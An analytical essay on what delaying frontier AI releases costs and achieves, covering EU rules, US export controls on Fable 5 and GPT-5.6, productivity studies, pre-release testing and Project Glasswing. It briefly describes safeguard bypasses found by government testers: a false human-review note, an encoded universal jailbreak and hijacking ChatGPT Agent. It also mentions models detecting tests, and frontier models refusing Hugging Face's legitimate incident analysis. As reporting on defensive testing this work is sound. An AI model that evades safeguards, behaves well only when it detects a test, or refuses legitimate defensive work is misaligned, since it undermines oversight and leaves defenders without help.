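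BEUC, the European consumer organisation, considers Apple's reason a pretext and points to an earlier case. Apple had also blamed the DMA for keeping the Live Translation feature of its AirPods out of the EU, then launched it there a few months later. The law was still in force, so it cannot have made a launch impossible. But it may have caused the delay, if Apple spent those months building a version that complied. We would need to know what Apple changed in the meantime to tell whether the reason was real or a pretext.

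Google's Gemini is a comparison case under the same law. In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must let rival assistants use the Android features that Gemini uses. Such proceedings last six months, carry no fines and end in binding instructions, and Bruegel (2026) gives 27 July as the date by which the Commission expected to decide. Google kept Gemini on sale in the meantime. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argues that Apple could have done the same, if necessary by leaving out some functions. The Gemini case weakens the claim that the DMA keeps advanced assistants out of Europe. It is weaker evidence about Siri AI, since giving rivals access to an established product may be easier than providing that access on the first day of a new one.

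Even the length of Apple's delay depends on the starting point. By November the two sides were describing their talks as constructive, and mobiFlip's author guesses that the finished Siri AI will arrive in the EU in spring 2027, at the same time as everywhere else. If so, EU iPhone users will have waited about half a year counting from autumn 2026, when Americans used the test version, and not at all counting from the release of the finished version.

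Siri AI is also unavailable in China, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026). China would be an especially useful comparison because, unlike the EU, it requires a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company opens many generative AI services to the public. The time between application and approval is a far better measure of delay than anything available for Europe. Without those dates for a good number of models, we can learn very little from the absence of one American product about how long the Chinese process takes.

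### Unclear rules, strict rules and slow regulators

Regulation can delay a release for different reasons. One is that a rule is unclear, so a company waits because its lawyers cannot tell whether the product is legal. One sign of this is that some companies accept the risk and release, while others with similar products wait. Another is that the delay ends when the regulator publishes guidance, even though the product has not changed.

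The gap between the EU and the UK looks like this kind of delay. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, yet the companies held back more models in the EU. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. The British regulator, the ICO, had consulted on the subject in some detail. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, for instance, asked who is responsible for personal data at each stage between a model's developer and the firm that uses it.

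If market size had a strong effect, the UK would have had more missing models than the EU, but it had fewer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that companies may leave the UK's fairly small market rather than comply with demanding rules there. Language can't explain most of the gap either, although it is a more plausible cause because American products need no translation for British users. GovAI attributes only nine cases across the two markets to non-regulatory causes of any kind.

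A strict rule causes delay even when everybody understands it, because the company has to change the product. The delay lasts as long as the engineering work, and new guidance does little to shorten it. Companies with similar products should all face this delay, and some will release a reduced version or give up on the market. The dispute over Siri AI is mostly about a strict rule. Apple complains of an "extreme interpretation" of the DMA, but the Commission has told it plainly that rivals must get equivalent access from the start, and Apple objects to that demand.

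When a regulator is slow, a company that has done its part must wait for an answer. The wait grows with the number of applications and shrinks when the regulator hires staff. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cannot cause this wait directly, because a developer needs no approval to launch. Late guidance can still leave the rules unclear, though. In 2025 the EU missed its own deadline for the Code of Practice that tells developers how to comply. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August*, press reports attributed the delay partly to giving participants more time to comment. The new date fell in the same month the duties began, which left developers little or no time to prepare.

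Separating these causes requires dates that companies and regulators usually keep in their files. Suppose a company launches a model in the United States on 1 March. It finishes adding European languages on 1 May and on that day asks a regulator whether it can use certain data. The regulator answers on 1 July, and the company then spends two months building a way for people to have their data removed before launching in the EU on 1 September. Comparing the two launch dates gives a delay of 184 days, but the rule accounts for only 123 of them, because without it the company could have launched on 1 May. The company spent 61 of those 123 days waiting for the answer and 62 meeting the requirement. Clear guidance published in advance would have saved the 61 days, but the company could also have saved them by sending its question on 1 March, while its staff were still working on the languages.

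## Putting a price on lost time

The cost of a late release depends on what customers use while they wait, and the developer can lose much more than society does. Suppose an architecture firm would pay $1,000 a month for a new model that does $1,500 worth of its work. The model comes out a month late, so the firm spends the $1,000 on a rival's model that does $1,400 worth of the work. The developer loses $1,000 in sales, but the rival gains the same amount. If the two models cost the same to run, society loses only the $100 difference in the value of the work. If the firm stays with the developer's own older model at the same price, the developer loses nothing, but the firm still loses the difference in value between the old model's work and the new one's.

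Society can also lose more than the developer. Suppose no other model could do the firm's work, and this one costs $400 a month to run. A month's delay then costs the developer $600 in profit and the firm $500 in net benefit, so society loses $1,100.

### Four weeks at a $50 billion company

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, argues that the developer's loss is serious. In a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that a company recoups much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release. After that, competitors catch up and margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". Bruegel had already reported in March 2025 that prices per fragment of text had dropped steeply and that AI companies were finding it harder to make a profit.

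A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3.85 billion every four weeks, but delaying a new model by four weeks costs it less than that because it keeps selling its older models. Suppose the new model would raise sales by 20% for the 26 weeks until rivals match it, and half of the extra revenue would pay for the computers that serve customers (these figures are invented). The model would then bring in an extra $5 billion in revenue and $2.5 billion in profit over that period. If the delay doesn't change the date when rivals catch up, the company has only 22 weeks of higher sales and loses $385 million in profit, a tenth of its four-week revenue.

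If the same check also delays the rivals, the company still gets its 26 weeks, just later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving $2.5 billion four weeks late costs about $19 million.

So Ball's argument works best when a check delays one company but not its rivals. Losing less than 1% of yearly revenue can then hurt the company more than that figure suggests. If the model cost $2.3 billion to train, the four-week delay would turn a $200 million gain on that model into a $185 million loss. But some of the missing profit goes to rivals, so society doesn't lose all of it.

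Ball adds that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. This is a good objection to a lasting restriction but a much weaker one to a delay of a few weeks, since a data centre earns money for years. Ball also has an interest in the matter, because he has taken a job at OpenAI, one of the companies affected (Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

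### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6

Ball was writing during two government interventions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

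At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

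The government was worried that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also argued that applying this standard to everyone would more or less stop new releases. Anthropic is the main source for these details and had a strong interest in making the flaw look minor.

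On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic sends those requests to the older Opus 4.8. Some of the cost to users therefore continued after the 19 days.

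On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected limits this severe. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch for that day. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reports that the model reached ordinary users on 9 July, so the release delay was 13 days.

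Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary, and that the review of up to 30 days in that month's executive order is voluntary too. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes this, arguing that OpenAI had just seen what the government did to Anthropic and would have taken the request as a threat. Ball complains at the start of the same post, published as FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval. This uncertainty raises the cost of a delay, because a company can prepare for a fixed 30-day review by starting it early, but not for a review with unknown requirements and no end date.

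The 13-day delay also postponed a price cut. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra, the middle model in the three-model series, as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. A firm that spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have switched to Terra paid an extra $65,000 over the 13 days. If Terra needs half as much computing, society lost that saving too. If OpenAI was instead accepting a smaller margin, the delay transferred the $65,000 from the firm to OpenAI.

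### Merged code with and without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 gave researchers a rare chance to measure what people lose when they have to go back to an older model. Usually, people who choose the newest model differ from those who don't, and may save it for their hardest tasks. But in June everyone lost Fable 5 at the same time, for reasons that had nothing to do with their work.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used this to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model used. Hua used these lines to identify 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the withdrawal, and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

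The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. Hua measured how this share differed among Fable 5 users between the periods with and without it, then subtracted the difference among other developers on the same dates. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a public holiday.

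Nearly everyone in the Fable 5 group stopped using it within a day, and most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could well be zero. Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary model upgrades between April and September 2026. In the week after they upgraded, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

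The merge rate can easily miss an improvement, though. Developers in the Fable 5 group were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before the model came out, which left little room for a rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the developer who wrote them, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied but is weak evidence of the code's quality. The merge rate also doesn't measure time. A developer who finishes a change in two hours with Fable 5 gets the same score as if it had taken four with Opus 4.8.

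The comparison also has only three days of data from before the withdrawal. After Fable 5 returned, its former users named it in 27% of their pull requests, perhaps partly because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name a model in their description, so the study covers a small part of the work.

The number of merged pull requests can rise further than the merge rate. Developers who switched models at an upgrade merged 2.4% more per week than those who did not, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. These data can't exclude a 10% increase in finished work, which would be very valuable, so Hua's title is too strong. The study makes a dramatic loss of output during the 19 days unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest loss from none.

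Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already handle. If so, a delay has little effect on their ordinary work and mainly holds up the few tasks that only the new model can do.

### Why studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban disagree

In an earlier natural experiment, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. Three papers compared GitHub users in Italy with users in nearby countries, and their results seem to contradict each other. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days. A later version of that work, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no significant overall effect on output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues,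 2025) found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%.

| Study | Developers | Period studied after the ban began | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 | Two business days for the main result | Whether a user published a software release | About 50% less likely, among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 | Four working days | Whether a user produced any output that day | No significant overall change |
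| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | The four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it | Number of new projects, code changes and pull requests | 6.4% lower without ChatGPT |

The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that others can download. Releases are rare. On a given day only 2.4% of the users in question published one, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output in the same study showed no significant change, and releases were back to normal by the third business day. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably spent the two days finding ways around the ban. A release that comes out on Wednesday instead of Monday is also only delayed, so it is misleading to say that "output fell by half".

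The 2024 version replaces the earlier one, covers more people and uses broader measures. It found that less experienced users produced slightly more without ChatGPT, possibly because they no longer had to deal with its mistakes. Italian users overall became less likely to close issues (reported problems or requests). But the main measure recorded only whether a user did anything on a given day, so a developer who saved three changes instead of five would count as unaffected. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts.

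The length of the study probably matters more. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, which four days are too short to capture. Their data cover 16 weeks, including the eight before the ban, so their result is the most relevant of the three to a month-long delay, although a longer period leaves more time for something else to change in Italy. They found the largest productivity gains from ChatGPT among beginners, the group that seemed to do better without it in the four-day study. Perhaps beginners manage well for a few days and then get stuck, but neither study can settle that.

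All of these results concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. They also measure the effect of losing a tool that Italians were already using, whereas customers keep the current model when a developer delays the next one. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and get around the ban with software that hides a user's location. Programmers would probably lose far more than 6.4% today if they had no AI at all, but much less if they only had to wait a month for the next version.

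According to the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the most exposed Italian industries returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the one-month chatbot ban. If a firm is worth 15 years of its profits, that loss equals nearly 16 months of profit, which is more than the ban could plausibly have cost in lost output. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules later, or something else may have hurt the same shares.

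### The worked price of a month

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides a more direct way to price a delay. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Each additional year of model progress cut task time by about 8%.

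If progress is steady, that comes to about 0.7% a month, or ten seconds on a 25-minute task. Having any model at all made a much bigger difference. People with AI worked fast enough to earn 81% more base pay per minute than people without it.

To convert the 0.7% into money, suppose that 10 million people each do 80 hours of AI-assisted work a month and that their time is worth $60 an hour (all three figures are invented). If their models are a month behind what they could have been, they lose about 5.5 million hours a month, worth roughly $330 million. A rule that delayed every developer's releases by a month would therefore cost about $4 billion a year for as long as it lasted.

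A single late release costs more per month of delay, because a new model usually contains more than one month's progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about two months apart in 2026. If 10 million people wait a month for a model with two months' progress, they lose about $660 million. If they can switch to a rival's model that is only a month behind, they lose $330 million. If the rival's model is equally good, they lose almost nothing apart from the trouble of switching.

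Adding these amounts to the $385 million the developer lost in the earlier example would count some money twice, because customers pay for a model out of the value they get from it.

The estimate is very uncertain even if the invented figures are right. Merali's result is barely statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. That implies a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 15% for a year's progress, so the $330 million could be anywhere from less than $20 million to about $650 million. The experiment also used a simple chat window with few tools. AI helped less on tasks that required several steps in other software, but today's coding agents do many of those steps themselves, so a month of progress could be worth more to someone who uses one.

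Hua's results are consistent with Merali's. Two months of progress at Merali's rate would save about 1.4% of task time, which is too small to detect in data that can't distinguish a 5% fall in merged work from a 10% rise.

### Slow organisations and urgent problems

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' capability. One of Merali's findings supports them. Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people produced with them hardly changed from one generation to the next. Merali concludes that users settle for a certain standard and leave the rest of the model's ability unused.

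If organisations are the bottleneck, a month's delay to a model may cost very little. Like the hospital that uses a 30-day hold to prepare, a company can often do most of its reorganising with the models already on the market and switch to the better one at the end.

The argument is much weaker when the preparation can't begin until the new model is out, and some users hardly need to prepare at all. In the three days before Fable 5 was withdrawn, the developers in Hua's study named it in 82% of the pull requests they identified as made with Claude. Hua selected these developers because they had tried the model early, so they are not typical. But a check that doesn't delay a slow organisation at all can still delay people like them by the full month.

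Supporters of faster release can also reply that averages hide the most valuable uses. A laboratory may want a new model for a problem that the old one can't solve. If the solution would be worth $1.2 billion a year, a month's delay costs $100 million, even if only one team uses the model for it. In medicine, a delay can also lead to deaths. Merali's finding that users limit the benefit is less reassuring here too, because scientists who let a model work alone can gain from each improvement in its output. But the loss is only this large if the team would have started at once and no available model could have done the job. The studies of lost access cover programmers and share prices, so they can't show how often both conditions hold in science or medicine.

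OpenAI objects that government control over access keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others, and says GPT-5.6 Sol is better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI wants to sell the model, but its point is reasonable. If attackers already have good tools, each week that a hospital or water company waits for a better one prolongs its exposure to attack. If the delayed model would also have been the attackers' best tool, the wait both harms and protects the hospital.

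The cost also depends on which defenders have to wait. The American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June had been without it for two weeks. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls four days later, it was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including those abroad.

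## Finding out what holding a model back achieves

Holding a model back before public release can help in two main ways, provided somebody uses the time. Testers can find faults for the developer to fix, and people who defend against misuse can prepare before attackers get the model.

When testers find a fault, the benefit of holding the model back is the exposure this prevents. Suppose testers need three weeks to find a fault, whether or not the model is on sale. A three-week hold then spares users all three weeks of exposure. If testers need ten weeks, the same hold shortens the exposure from ten weeks to seven.

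### Faults found before and after release

In the best-documented cases, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), try to break developers' safeguards with the developers' cooperation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their work on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers could get past the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards for harmful requests in general. It encoded the conversation so that the filters missed it. Anthropic patched the first fault but redesigned its safeguards in response to the second, because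 a patch would have stopped only that technique.

Anthropic says the testers found faults both before and after release, but it doesn't say which faults they found before release and which after. Its account therefore can't show how many faults holding the model back stopped from reaching the public.

The record is clearer for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user in a web browser. Before it launched in July 2025, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety made 110 attempts to defeat its safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds and that engineers fixed the faults before launch.

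CAISI also had early access, but it found two further faults only when it tested the released product, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first it thought attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both faults within one business day.

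A longer hold would have caught these faults only if CAISI had used the time to examine the finished product and had kept looking after its first, reassuring conclusion. The repair was quick, so nearly all the exposure came in the days between launch and discovery, which also limits how much a hold could have helped.

Three months of safeguard testing need not delay a release by three months. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, and OpenAI released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 during that time. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI says the work needed in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI did not tie the testing to a single launch, and it concludes that continuing work can find more than a one-off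 test before release.

Both companies published their accounts on the same day and chose which cases to describe. The accounts are good evidence that outside testers can find serious faults, but they can't show how often testing typically finds them.

Repaired safeguards also need to be retested. When AISI examined GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. AISI could have used a few more days to test that version.

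Some testing can be sped up by using more computers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. On 10,000 such chips, that search would take about 70 hours. Expert work like CAISI's is much harder to speed up this way.

Other tests measure a model's abilities rather than look for faults to fix. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology tests it ran with OpenAI's filters switched off. The model was highly capable on all of them. A developer can use such a result to decide how strong its filters need to be, but this protects people only if there is time to strengthen the filters before release.

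### Days instead of weeks

Developers and testers rarely publish how many days a test took. NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, says only that an earlier American and British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place during "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

The time testers get with a model before release seems to be shrinking. In July 2026, some said they were getting days where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testing time shrinks by a larger proportion than the window does, because testers first have to learn the model's quirks. A team that needs two days for that has 19 days left for testing in a three-week window, but only one in a three-day window.

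Testers are short of model access and money as well as time. They often share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limit. Waiting twice as long would let them run twice as many tests, but the developer could achieve the same without a delay by doubling the limit. Hard tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says one client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

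Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so a tester has "to stay on their good side". A tester who complains about a three-day window may not get access next time. Even a quite short guaranteed testing period would remove some of that pressure.

Extra testing time is less useful when a model can recognise a test. If the model behaves well because it has detected the test, another week of similar tests will produce more good behaviour without showing how it acts in ordinary use.

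### The head start from Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos is the best example of a company holding back a model so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes. On 7 April the company announced that, instead of putting Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, it would give the model to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

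Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and over 40 other organisations got access too. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

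The length of the head start depends on what counts as its end. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw it three days later. But only vetted users got the less restricted Mythos models. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

A rival may have ended the head start much sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in tests of cyberattacks. Mythos did much better on other tests, such as ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, though AISI's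 six-hour jailbreak suggests that a skilled attacker might have got around them. Defenders outside Glasswing gained a strong model on the same day as attackers did.

Anthropic and about 50 partners used their time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to a progress report with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

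Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, whatever their severity | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
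| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because maintainers had asked for direct reports. Maintainers had repaired 14% of the 530, which is under 2% of the nearly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm eventually. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He is right that outsiders could not check the total of 10,000. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The benchmark results are evidence against this, although they test building attacks, which is not quite the same as finding flaws. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at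 risk, that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw, and that some fixes are made without public notice. It also admits that Mythos was adding to the load on an overloaded system.

Once maintainers have more reports than they can handle, another month of searching with a better model mostly adds to the backlog. Paying people to check reports and write repairs would help more. Some of the work also did not need a restricted model. Customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Anthropic says this went faster largely because those firms were fixing their own code.

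### Whether attackers did less damage

In an independent check, Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared the public vulnerability records of 13 Glasswing firms with those of Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not serve. Anything that raised disclosures everywhere in the spring of 2026 should have raised them in both groups.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This answers part of Schneier's criticism, at least for large companies with their own security staff.

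The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall just because firms disclose more flaws. If attackers exploit 14 of a firm's 1,000 disclosed flaws, and the firm then finds and discloses another 1,800 that no attacker uses, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.5%.

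So the extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, although this was a real danger because a published flaw shows them where to look. There is no sign yet that attackers exploited fewer flaws. That benefit may come later, because attackers might eventually have found some of those 1,800 flaws themselves. Mosk's data also can't show whether users installed the repairs, which protect nobody until they are installed.

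Firms outside the programme benefited indirectly. Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software makers, had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### Who finds a substitute first

Defenders need a head start because they have more to do. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker can also study the patch to work out what it fixed.

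In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this race as a game in which a laboratory decides who gets a new model and when. Giving the model to both sides at once speeds up both, which can leave defenders no better off or even worse off. Keeping it from everyone leaves both sides with the older model. Giving it to defenders first gives them an advantage, and this policy did best across all the estimates they tried. Those estimates came from a panel of language models, so they are a weak guide to the size of the benefit. They also assume that attackers can get the new abilities only from the laboratory's release.

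*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. Attackers who can't get the restricted model look for a substitute, such as stolen weights, access bought through a middleman or a competitor's model. Defenders look for substitutes too, but a volunteer maintainer has fewer options than a state agency or a large criminal group. Commey shows that restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do.

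In his baseline, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, which is 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. The chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t). After one year, it is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

Immediate release would raise both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model were equally useful to each, defenders would gain more. Commey assumes in his baseline that it is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95 on his scale), but defenders still gain slightly more after weighting by usefulness (0.47 against 0.43).

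He also adds up how long each side has access, counting later years for less. If a side finds a substitute at rate r and the discount rate is d, its average total is r ÷ (d × (r + d)). At his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, so restriction gives adversaries an average advantage of a little over two discounted months. Defenders still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

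This calculation leaves out opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, so it does not make immediate release the best policy. Restriction may keep the model from them almost completely, while release gives them nearly its full power. Commey adds these attackers to the calculation, along with the benefits of wide use and the fact that nobody can recall published weights, and scores four policies. A score closer to zero is better.

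| Policy | Score in the baseline | Share of 2,048 settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Public weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate the argument, so the shares are not probabilities. When he narrows or widens those ranges, the share of settings in which controlled access wins varies from 7.7% to 32.3%. His open policies also let anyone download the weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models and sell access, which they can monitor and withdraw. The ranking therefore doesn't carry over directly to a model like Fable 5, but the question of who finds a substitute first does.

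Nobody has measured those waiting times. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is much shorter than 1.05 years, but some people can't run a model even after it is released. The developer of Kimi K3, a large downloadable Chinese model, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A well-funded criminal group might be able to rent them, but a small hospital probably could not.

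Safeguards can also stop defenders from using a model they have already paid for. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they ran on their own machines.

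Commey gives a formula for whether a head start works. Defenders have to put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If defenders finish at a rate of m a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of s, and the head start lasts t years, the chance of success is

m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × t)).

In the baseline, m is 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. A head start of 63 days, the gap between the Glasswing announcement and Fable 5, succeeds 33% of the time. Doubling the head start to 126 days raises the chance of success to 50%, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 54% with no extra delay. The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages can't be used to judge Glasswing, but they show why it can be worth paying for more repair staff before asking for more time.

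### Liability and the reason to hurry

Defenders also need a reason to use a head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one flaw to break in. Early access gives the bank time to search alone. Its liability, the share of the harm from a breach that it has to pay for, determines how hard it searches.

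Full liability makes the bank bear the whole cost of its own carelessness, but it isn't always best, because an attacker who expects quick repairs has a reason to hurry. Suppose, using invented figures, that raising the bank's share of the cost from 60% to 100% makes it spend another $5 million on security, but expected harm falls by only $3 million because the attacker also searches faster. The stricter rule then leaves society $2 million worse off.

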